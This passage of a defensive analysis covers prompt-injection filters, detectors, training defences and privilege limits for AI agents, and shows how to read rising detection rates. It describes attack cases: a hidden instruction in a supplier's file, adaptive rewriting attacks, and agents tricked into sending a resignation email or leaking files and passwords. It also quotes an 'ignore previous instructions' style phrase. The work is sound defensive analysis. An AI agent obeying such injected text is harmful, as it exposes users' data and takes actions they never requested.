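If its filter misses injections in long files or stops too many tasks, the buyer's firm can still process the supplier's file before the assistant's model reads it, change the model itself, or limit what the model can do afterwards.

### Checking each source as it arrives

The assistant's software can identify the source of each piece of a prompt until it joins them. Suppose the buyer's request combines a 1,500-token system prompt, 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation, 2,500 tokens of company records and the supplier's 8,000-token file. The 40-token instruction makes up 0.25% of the assembled prompt but 0.5% of the file. A detector that checks the file on arrival reads half as much text. It also avoids the system prompt, whose own instructions could cause false alarms.

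Some sources divide naturally into smaller pieces. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each product review or comment on a web page can be its own segment. If a detector flags one comment, the software can drop it and keep the rest of the page, and the site's owner can trace the user who wrote it.

The software should store each piece of text with its source. A firm can then set a lower detection threshold for a new supplier's file than for its own price list. It can also mark outside text for the model. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking data as separate from instructions makes injection harder, and even putting outside text inside XML tags can help. The protection may be slight, since at least 90% of attacks still succeeded when Liu and colleagues put delimiters around their long documents.

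Keeping these records accurate takes work. A note the assistant writes from the supplier's file needs the supplier's label too, because the instruction may have carried over. After a few months, much of the firm's own text could be labeled as coming from outsiders.

The software can also remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white type on a white page, tiny print and comments in a page's source code. This would have removed the instruction from the supplier's file if done before plain-text extraction discarded the colours. It should also stop many web injections, because most of them are hidden.

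But some hidden text is useful. Image descriptions help blind readers, and a lawyer may want a summary of a contract's tracked changes. Stripping hidden text also doesn't remove a visible instruction on page nine of a document that nobody reads closely.

### A cheap detector first and a costly model second

A small detector can scan every document and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger model. In a made-up example, a firm receives a million documents a month, 1,000 of which contain an injection. The small detector costs 0.05 cents per document and the large model costs 2 cents. The large model catches 90% of the injections it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents.

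| Arrangement | Documents the large model reads | Monthly cost | Injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model reads everything | 1,000,000 | $20,000 | 900 | 19,980 |
| Small detector first, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% | 50,750 | $1,515 | 720 | 999 |
| Small detector first, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20% | 200,750 | $4,515 | 855 | 3,996 |

The arrangement in the second row costs about a thirteenth as much as using the large model on everything, but it misses 280 injections instead of 100. The small detector misses 200 of them, and those never reach the large model, so even a perfect large model would catch only 800.

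The small detector should therefore have a much lower threshold than it would if it blocked documents by itself. A false alarm at this stage adds 2 cents and a short delay instead of stopping the task. In the third row, the lower threshold triples the cost and catches 135 more injections.

The table assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. But both are more likely to wrongly flag a security handbook than an invoice, so there would probably be more false alarms than the table shows.

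Long documents worsen the problem of misses that a second stage can't correct. If the small detector truncates the supplier's file and misses the instruction, the large model won't receive the file, even though it could easily read all of it. Difficult wording has a similar effect. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that attackers can hide an injection in a puzzle or role-play that a small guard model can't decode but the assistant's model can. A guard as capable as the assistant would make every prompt slower and more expensive to process. Using two stages reduces that expense but doesn't catch the injections that the small model misses.

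A firm can avoid some of these misses by sending certain documents to the large model whatever their score. Files from unfamiliar senders would be a sensible choice when the agent that reads them can also send email.

### Removing the instruction and keeping the document

Rejecting the supplier's file leaves the buyer without a summary. A filter that deletes the 40-token instruction would let the assistant summarise the rest.

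#### PISanitizer

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, find the instruction by deliberately getting a separate model to obey it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The software gives the document to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the request "Do anything you are told to do in the following context." The model has no tools, so its obedience does no harm.
2. The model produces a single token. The software records how much attention each token in the document received in that calculation.
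3. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, which calculate attention separately. For each document token, the software averages the attention over the heads in a layer, then takes the highest of the layers' averages as the token's score.
4. The software smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and looks for peaks. Peaks within about ten tokens of each other form one group, since an instruction is usually a continuous run of words.
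5. If the highest-scoring group exceeds a threshold, the software deletes it. It then repeats the procedure, up to five times in total, in case the document contains more than one injection.

The cleaned document then goes to the assistant's own model, which can be a closed one such as GPT-5. The method is meant to put the attacker in a dilemma, because an instruction that strongly compels a model to follow it should also attract the attention that leads to its removal. The method doesn't need a detector to judge the whole document first.

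The researchers tested PISanitizer on six tasks with inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The Combined attack uses several well-known tricks together, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The GCG attack uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that makes the model follow the injected instructions. The attack success rates below are averages over the six tasks. The column on harmless inputs shows how often the model correctly identified which of 30 paragraphs a summary described when there was no attack.

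| Defence | Combined attack | GCG attack | Right paragraph, no attack | Seconds per input, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 95% | 100% | 9.6 |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 100% | 10.1 |
| PromptLocate | 1% | 3% | 27% | 761 |
| DataFilter, a model trained to filter out instructions | 21% | 20% | 33% | 15.9 |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data | 23% | 96% | 99% | 14.9 |
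| PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o to find and remove injections | 56% | 92% | 100% | 10.8 |

PISanitizer removed an average of 0.81 tokens from each harmless document. In attacked documents, it removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. At those rates, it would delete 36 of the 40 tokens in the supplier's instruction, along with nine harmless tokens that could include a price or a delivery date. Code completion declined most in the tests, with its score falling from 0.42 to 0.37 under the Combined attack.

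The harmless texts were research papers, government reports, news, encyclopedia passages and code. Geng and colleagues assume that such data doesn't normally contain instructions, but many business documents do. A safety manual or a supplier's returns policy contains instructions throughout, and PISanitizer might delete some of them. A firm that uses it should keep the original file and show the user what the software removed.

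The researchers also tried six attacks designed to evade PISanitizer. One inserted the letter X ten times between the tokens of the instruction to break up the peaks, and another searched for wording that attracted little attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time.

Within months, a group including some of the same researchers published a stronger attack in *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model rewrite each injection in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. If every version failed, the model revised them based on the defended system's response, making the text subtler if the defence had caught it and more commanding if the assistant had ignored it. This attack succeeded 86% of the time against PISanitizer, compared with 4% for the Combined attack in the same tests.

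This result suggests the dilemma is weaker than it looked. A passage written as an author's note may influence a summary without getting much attention from a model that is checking for commands. The attacker needs repeated access to the defended system, which is easy to get for a public product but harder for a firm's private assistant.

PISanitizer also had mixed results in agents. In PIArena's tests, it lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 42% to 7%, but it had no effect on web page attacks from the WASP benchmark, which succeeded 37% of the time without it and 38% with it.

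#### PromptLocate

PromptLocate, developed by Jia and colleagues, uses a detector to narrow down which part of an input is malicious. It first cuts each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have very different embeddings. The resulting segments can be shorter than a sentence, so an instruction inserted mid-sentence can be separated from the harmless words around it.

The next step uses a detector called DataSentinel, which the researchers retrained to recognise partial instructions. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text has probably overridden the prompt.

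PromptLocate checks the document from its beginning up to a chosen segment, because checking each segment separately would miss an instruction spread over several. In a document of 1,000 segments, if the first 500 appear clean, it checks the first 750, and if those appear contaminated, it checks the first 625. Halving the range each time, it needs about ten checks to find the segment at which the text first appears contaminated. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the remaining text appears clean.

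An injection may also include data for its instruction, such as a fake review to summarise, which a detector of instructions can miss. PromptLocate therefore examines the text after each instruction it finds and calculates a score for every possible end of the injected data:

score = log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text + suspected data)

P is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, would produce the later text. A positive score means the suspected data makes the later text less likely, which suggests the data doesn't belong in the document.

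The search works only if the detector flags text that contains the instruction and passes text that doesn't. In Geng and colleagues' tests of PISanitizer, the original DataSentinel flagged every harmless long input in all six tasks. If the retrained version also flags any text above a certain length, the search will stop where the text becomes long enough to trigger a false alarm, and the program will delete a harmless segment and start again.

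This could explain both the 761 seconds and the fall in correct paragraphs from 100% to 27%. Geng and colleagues attribute the slowness to the number of segments PromptLocate must classify, and the loss of accuracy to the harmless text it deletes. PromptLocate also protected Liu and colleagues' long documents only partially. It may be more useful after an incident, when investigators already know that a file contains an injection and can wait several minutes to find it.

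### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the assistant's model not to follow injected instructions. MetaSecAlign is trained on pairs of answers to the same contaminated input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is a related approach that trains a model to give outside content the least authority.

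Training requires no extra software from the user and adds no separate scan. But only someone who can change the model can train it, so a firm that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer. Training can also make the model less useful. In the PISanitizer tests, the undefended Llama model scored 0.32 on questions about research papers and 0.42 on code, while MetaSecAlign scored 0.23 and 0.24. The two models scored about the same on the other four tasks.

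The attack success rate of 96% under GCG shows the limits of this training. GCG needs access to the model's weights, so it mainly threatens open models, but simpler attacks can work on closed ones. In PIArena, Geng and colleagues added requests for content such as an advertisement or a phishing link to short encyclopedia passages, worded to suit the passage. The requests succeeded 31% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% with GPT-5 and 83% with Gemini 3 Pro. The platform joins the user's request and the passage into one text, so these models may have lacked the separate labels that a product can give to outside content. Newer models may also resist better.

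Developers have to keep repeating the training as attacks change. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. A language model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses these to improve the injection over several rounds. OpenAI trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that work, and then trains the agent against the successful attacks.

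In one example, the attacking model planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation. OpenAI says it has since given all Atlas users a newly trained model, but the post includes no success rates from before or after the training.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

All the measures so far are meant to keep the model from obeying the instruction. David C recommends assuming that it sometimes will. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers LLMs inherently confusable. The most important protections are therefore rules in ordinary software that restrict the system's actions whatever the model outputs.

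#### Least privilege

Lecture slides from UT Austin, which credit the idea to OpenAI, describe an attack as an untrusted source combined with a dangerous sink. A sink is a tool that can change or disclose something, such as a mail program or a command line. The slides cite EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft Copilot leak files. In the buyer's case, the source is the supplier's file and the sink is the tool that sends email outside the firm. If the assistant can't use that tool while the file is in its prompt, it can't send the quotations, even if the model follows malicious instructions in the file.

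David C describes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. For example, once a buyer's assistant opens a supplier's file, it can no longer search the buyer's mailbox, because the supplier has no right to do so. The rule depends on a record of where each text came from.

The rule severely restricts an assistant whose job is to work with outsiders' text. For example, it would block the buyer's legitimate request to compare the new file with earlier quotations in the mailbox. The Record reports that the proposer of one such rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A firm could instead let the assistant search the mailbox but not send anything outside, which would stop the theft and still allow the comparison.

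#### Separating the plan from the text

A less drastic design fixes the plan before the model sees any outside text. CaMeL, developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich in 2025, works out from the user's request which actions to take and how data may move between them. Ordinary software then enforces security policies on every action. For the buyer, the plan would be to open the file, summarise it and display the summary. The injected instruction could still distort the summary, but it couldn't add a mailbox search to the plan.

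This works badly if the next step depends on the content of the text. If the buyer asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier requests in an email, the plan can't be completed until a model has read the email. Jia and colleagues note that someone also has to write suitable policies for each task, and that attackers can get around them by using only permitted actions. For example, if the plan already includes a reply to the supplier, an attacker could try to use an injection to put confidential prices in that reply. Geng and colleagues add that these policies don't suit tasks such as summarising or answering questions, where the harm may be in the answer itself.

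#### Asking a person

OpenAI's browser agent is designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI also recommends that users keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and give it narrow tasks. A broad request, such as to review all emails and take whatever action is needed, makes it easier for an injection to redirect the agent.

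Asking a person to confirm each action takes time and works only if they read the requests carefully. If an employee has to approve 200 actions a day at ten seconds each, the approvals take 33 minutes a day. If one action in 10,000 comes from an injection, the employee sees a malicious one about every 50 working days. After weeks of harmless requests, many people would approve it without looking. A firm can reduce the burden by asking only about payments, deletions and new recipients, and by showing the exact address and attachments in each request.

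David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### Whether filtering can be enough

Neither OpenAI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a filter to solve prompt injection. David C of the NCSC warns buyers about any product that claims to stop it. He is especially sceptical of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

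OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds to the doubt by reporting that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Some attacks contain no instruction at all. In PIArena, Geng and colleagues planted false information in passages that a model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defence and 67% of the time with PISanitizer, which had no command to find. If the supplier's file falsely claims that a competitor has gone out of business, a filter would need accurate information about the competitor to detect the lie.

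Filters still have practical advantages. A firm can install one within days without retraining its model or redesigning its agents, and scanning a document like the supplier's costs about a cent. A filter also produces the records vendors use to calculate detection rates, so a firm without one would know much less about what reaches its agents. Red Hat compares filters to web application firewalls, which don't replace a secure design but do catch known attacks on applications their owners can't properly secure.

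A filter can also make the other measures easier to use. In the third row of the staged example, 145 of the 1,000 injections get through. If the model obeys one in ten of those, about 15 lead to an action the user didn't request, and a rule against sending files to new addresses could stop most of the thefts among them. This estimate applies to attackers who send the same text to everyone. An attacker who can test an injection against the same products will send a version that gets past them all, so only the limits on the agent's actions can still prevent harm.

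David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The buyer's firm could still use an assistant to summarise suppliers' files, but without giving it access to the mailbox.

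## What a rising detection rate implies

How tightly the buyer's firm should restrict its assistant depends partly on whether attacks are becoming more common. A detection rate can rise because attacks increase, but also because agents read more outside text, inputs get longer, or the vendor changes its detector or gains different customers. Only some of these changes put the firm in more danger, so a fivefold rise in detections within two months, like the one Check Point reported for long payloads, isn't necessarily a reason to act quickly.

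### What can raise the rate

Each cause should leave its own trace in a vendor's records:

| Cause | Trace in the data |
|---|---|
| More attackers | More distinct injected texts from more sources, even at the same input length and among the same customers |
| Agents reading more outside content | More inputs with an injection, but the same number per thousand documents read |
| Longer inputs | A higher total, but a steady rate among inputs of the same length |
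| A changed detector or threshold | A jump on the release date; the old and new versions disagree about the same inputs |
| A changed customer mix | A rise in the total, but not among customers who were there throughout |
| More security testing | Bursts of near-identical attacks from a few accounts, often in well-known wording |

An increase in attackers is easy to confuse with an increase in how many outside documents agents read, because both put more real injections into the agents' inputs. Suppose one outside document in 10,000 carries an injection. If an agent puts five documents into each input, about one input in 2,000 contains an injection. With 25 documents, it's about one in 400, so the firm's exposure has risen fivefold although no attacker has done anything new.

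Agents also read the same text many times. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from two weeks on a large agent platform. In the median request, 98.1% of the input came from a cache of text the system had already processed. The median session had two requests, but one in a hundred had 250 or more. If the buyer's agent opened the supplier's file at the start of such a session and resent it with every request, that one file could produce 250 detections.

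Scheduled jobs multiply the count further. When Zheng and colleagues weighted recurring jobs by how often they ran, the median interval between runs was 5.5 minutes. A job that reread the supplier's file at that interval would add about 260 detections a day.

A change in customer mix can be hard to see in pooled figures. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The monthly median input length stayed roughly the same, yet users who joined later typically sent longer prompts. Heavy users dominate the monthly figures because these pool all requests. On the agent platform, the busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of the requests, so a vendor that signs one large customer could see its pooled detection rate change within days.

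Some detected attacks come from security testers rather than hostile users. Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection* draws on thousands of security assessments in 2025, including penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems. Prompt injection ranked among the top ten critical and high-severity findings on internal company systems. If the client's detector runs during such a test, it correctly records the testers' prompts as malicious. Automated tools can send many of these prompts, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large number of findings from a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may be one attack repeated thousands of times. A vendor can limit this problem by asking customers to label their test accounts and counting distinct texts as well as detections.

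### A fivefold rise with no new attacks

Suppose that a detector reads long inputs in segments and wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless segments, with independent errors. Nobody attacks at all. Over two months, the typical long input grows from 10 segments to 50, which is from about 5,000 to 25,000 tokens if each segment has 512. By the segment formula, the share of long inputs that the detector flags changes as follows:

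Before: 1 − 0.9998^10 ≈ 0.2%

After: 1 − 0.9998^50 ≈ 1.0%

Short prompts still fit in one segment, so their rate stays at 0.02%. A chart of these numbers would look much like Check Point's, with a flat line for short inputs and a line for long inputs that rises fivefold to about 1%.

The example is hypothetical, but the published figures don't rule it out. Check Point's chapter doesn't report input lengths or the detector's false-positive rate, and the detector may not process inputs in segments.

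Longer inputs are also a less plausible explanation if some of the detections were real. Suppose half of the 0.2% in March were real injections, and these stayed at 0.1% of long inputs. The segment FPR would then be 0.01%, and false alarms would have to reach 0.9% in May. That would take about 90 segments per input, a ninefold increase in length. Clustered errors also mean that inputs would have to grow more, because extra segments in a document that the detector already flags don't add to the count.

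### How fast prompts are growing

Several large datasets track how quickly prompts have grown, and none shows close to a fivefold increase in two months. The last column of the table converts each change to a two-month pace, assuming steady growth.

| Data | Measure | Reported change | Pace over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models | Average input tokens per request | From about 1,500 to over 6,000 | At most about 26% |
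| Datadog, median customer | Input and output tokens per request | More than doubled in a year | At least 12% |
| Datadog, customers at the 90th percentile | Input and output tokens per request | Quadrupled in a year | 26% |
| Nixon and colleagues | Median input tokens per request | Broadly stable over a year | About zero |

The first row comes from *State of AI* (2026), which gives the period of growth as the past year in one place and as the time since early 2024 in another. The table uses the shorter period, which gives the faster pace. The Datadog rows come from *State of AI Engineering*, which is based on records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog's monitoring software. The introduction to the paper by Nixon and colleagues mentions a shift toward longer inputs, but the monthly figures show little change.

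With 26% growth in two months, the typical input in the hypothetical case would go from 10 segments to between 12 and 13, and its detection rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.25%. Steady growth in length can therefore explain only a small part of a fivefold rise.

On OpenRouter, programming caused most of the growth in average prompt length. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed roughly the same length. A vendor whose customers write software could therefore see its inputs lengthen quickly, while one that protects office chatbots might notice no change.

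Requests from agents are longer still. The median input on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied was 70,026 tokens, and a tenth of inputs exceeded about 229,000. (They also report medians of 52,000 tokens for user-started tasks and 27,400 for automatically started ones. Both are below the overall median, so the three figures probably don't cover the same requests.) *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a median between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens for another deployment. By comparison, requests in Nixon and colleagues' dataset averaged about 5,850 tokens.

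Because of this gap, the average length of a vendor's inputs can grow much faster than the length of any one kind of input. An input of 70,000 tokens has 137 segments and, at a segment FPR of 0.02%, a 2.7% chance of a false alarm. Suppose a vendor's long inputs all had 10 segments in March, and by May 31% of them were agent requests of 137 segments. The average would rise to about 50 segments, and the false-alarm rate would again go from 0.2% to 1.0%. A shift that large in two months would be unusual, but it's more plausible than every customer sending documents five times as long.

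Longer inputs don't always contain more outside text. Datadog estimates that system prompts made up 69% of its customers' input tokens in March 2026. Longer system prompts can add false alarms without adding exposure to injection, because outsiders normally can't write in them.

### The evidence for a real increase

The stable detection rate for short payloads is the best evidence in Check Point's own data against several alternative explanations for the rise in long ones. If the company had lowered its threshold for all inputs, the rate for short payloads should have risen too. It should also have risen if new customers had attracted more attacks of every kind, or if a wave of testers had typed well-known attacks into chatbots. The stable rate does not rule out causes that affect only long inputs, such as more false alarms per input or a higher limit on how much text the detector reads.

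Agents have spread quickly enough to make greater exposure plausible. According to Netskope, the share of organisations using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose from less than 1% to 75% in a year, and average weekly prompts per organisation rose from 1,498 to 4,731. Transactions with remote MCP servers rose by 375% in ten weeks. Datadog found that the share of organisations using software frameworks for building agents rose from just over 9% to nearly 18% in a year.

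More requests do not by themselves raise a detection rate, because they include harmless inputs as well as malicious ones. The rate rises only if a typical long input contains more outside text, or if that text is more often malicious. Netskope also reports that the number of MCP users rose by 250% in the same ten weeks, so transactions per user rose by only about 36%. Agents bring in outside text, but they also bring longer harmless inputs, so their spread is about equally consistent with a rise in real injections and a rise in false alarms.

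The web scans show a much smaller increase than Check Point's chart. Google found a 32% rise over three months, equivalent to about 20% over two. If injected pages had kept multiplying at that pace through the spring, agents would also have had to encounter about four times as many of them per input to produce Check Point's fivefold rise. This comparison is rough because the scans don't cover emails or private files, where growth may have been faster.

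Reports of actual attacks show that criminals use prompt injection, but they don't give a growth rate. ITPro describes a phishing email in which attackers hid text to confuse the AI system that sorts suspicious messages. The article also reports an 89% annual rise in "AI-enabled attacks". That figure covers attackers who use AI, so it isn't evidence of more prompt injection.

This evidence makes a real increase in prompt injection likely, mainly because agents now read more material that outsiders can write. It is much weaker evidence of how large the increase is.

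### A test that would separate the causes

A vendor could find out how much of a rise is real by changing how it measures:

1. Freeze the detector. The vendor keeps running the March version, with its threshold and length limit, on later traffic alongside the current version. Any difference between the two results comes from the product.
2. Follow a fixed panel of organisations that used the same products throughout, and leave out their labelled test accounts.
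3. Report the rate separately for bands of input length, because a single "long" group can change in composition.
4. Audit random samples of flagged and unflagged inputs from every band each month, without telling the reviewers which month an input comes from.
5. Count distinct injections and their sources, so that a file which an agent reads 250 times counts once.

Length bands allow the vendor to divide a rise into two parts. Suppose that the frozen detector gives these results for the panel:

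| Length of input | Share of inputs, March | Share of inputs, May | Detection rate, March | Detection rate, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 tokens | 95% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Over 10,000 tokens | 5% | 40% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| All inputs | 100% | 100% | 0.17% | 0.86% |

The total has risen fivefold, by 0.69 percentage points. For each band, the vendor multiplies the change in its share by its average rate over the two months, and the change in its rate by its average share:

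Effect of the changed shares: −0.35 × 0.1% + 0.35 × 1.75% ≈ 0.58 points

Effect of the changed rates: 0.775 × 0% + 0.225 × 0.5% ≈ 0.11 points

Longer inputs account for 84% of the rise. The same calculation works with customers in place of length bands.

The split doesn't show whether the flagged inputs were malicious, so the audit is still necessary. Suppose the panel's rate for long inputs goes from 0.2% in March to 1.0% in May, and reviewers read 200 flagged inputs from each month. In March, half of them contain an injection, which puts detected injections at 0.1% of long inputs. If a tenth of the May sample contains an injection, the figure for May is also 0.1%, and false alarms caused the whole rise. If half of it does, the figure is 0.5%, and detected injections rose as fast as the detection rate. The 95% interval for the share of May's flagged inputs that contain an injection is about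 6% to 15% in the first case and 43% to 57% in the second, so reading 400 inputs across the two months would be enough to tell the cases apart. If the detector works in segments, reviewers can start with the flagged segment and the text around it instead of reading 70,000 tokens.

Attackers change their wording, so a frozen detector may catch a smaller share of injections each month and understate the increase. The samples of unflagged inputs can reveal this if there are many misses. The vendor can also insert recent injections into harmless documents and measure how many the frozen detector catches in each length band. A fixed panel excludes new customers, who may use agents more than established ones, so its trend shouldn't be treated as the trend for the whole market.

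### From a rate to expected harm

Even a well-measured rise in injections doesn't say how many will succeed. A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected successes = inputs × prevalence × share missed × ASR

If a firm's assistant reads a million inputs, 0.1% contain an injection, the filter misses 20% of those and the model obeys 2% of the ones it receives, the result is:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 4

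The filter catches 800 of the 1,000 injections, and four of the remaining 200 succeed. The table shows what happens to these four successes after three changes that each make the detector flag more inputs. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| What changes | Real injections flagged | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers plant five times as many injections | From 800 to 4,000 | From 4 to 20 |
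| Longer inputs cause more false alarms | 800 before and after | 4 before and after |
| The filter stops truncating long inputs and misses 20% of injections instead of 84% | From 160 to 800 | From 17 to 4 |

In the last row, detections of real injections rise fivefold while the expected harm falls by about three-quarters. A firm that saw only the rising rate might conclude that its new filter had failed.

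A low rate can still matter to an organisation that processes many inputs. At the same prevalence, miss rate and ASR, an organisation with Netskope's average of 4,731 prompts a week would have about one successful attack a year. One with 200,000 prompts a week, a level that only the top 1% of organisations reach, would have about 42 a year.

The estimate is an average, and the actual number of successful attacks is much less predictable when texts are repeated. Suppose all 200 missed injections come from one file and the model either always follows its wording or never does. At a 2% ASR, the average is still four successes, but there is a 2% chance of 200 and a 98% chance of none.

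Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. According to Check Point Research, the most common aim in the attacks it reviewed from late 2025 was to extract the system prompt, which can reveal an assistant's rules and tools. That is usually less harmful than stealing the buyer's quotations. The same report describes a controlled test in which one malicious calendar invitation caused Perplexity's Comet browser to leak a user's saved passwords. A firm should therefore estimate successes separately for each action its agent can take, and give the most weight to the most harmful ones.

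#### Choosing a success rate

The ASR is often the least certain of the four numbers, because it depends on the model, its task and the attacker's effort. Earlier tests of commercial models give very different results for the same 200 missed injections:

| Test | ASR | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web injections, with two closed-source models summarising pages | 0.6% | 1 |
| The illustrative rate used above | 2% | 4 |
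| Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 36 |
| Requests worded to suit a passage, with GPT-5 answering questions | 70% | 140 |

In the table, moving from careless web injections to text written for a particular task can raise the expected number more than a hundredfold, far more than the fivefold rise in Check Point's chart. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the tests define success differently. The models in the bottom two rows also have newer successors, which may resist injections better. A firm should use results for the model it runs, from both the developer's system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests) and an independent test. Both sets of tests should use tools and tasks like the firm's own.

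Single-attempt rates measure the risk from an attacker who plants one text and waits, but a persistent attacker can try again. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one success more than quadrupled, from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, 12 would have given a 90% chance. Repetition helped much less than that, probably because nearly every attempt failed on some tasks, while attempts on others soon succeeded.

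A filter slows a persistent attacker and leaves a record of the attempts. With a 20% miss rate and a 2% ASR, each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them give the attacker a 55% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

The filter would flag about 160 of those attempts. They would add very little to a vendor's monthly rate, and an analyst might dismiss them as one attack repeated. But a series of similar flagged inputs from one source gives the firm that receives them a reason to look for the 40 or so attempts that the filter missed.
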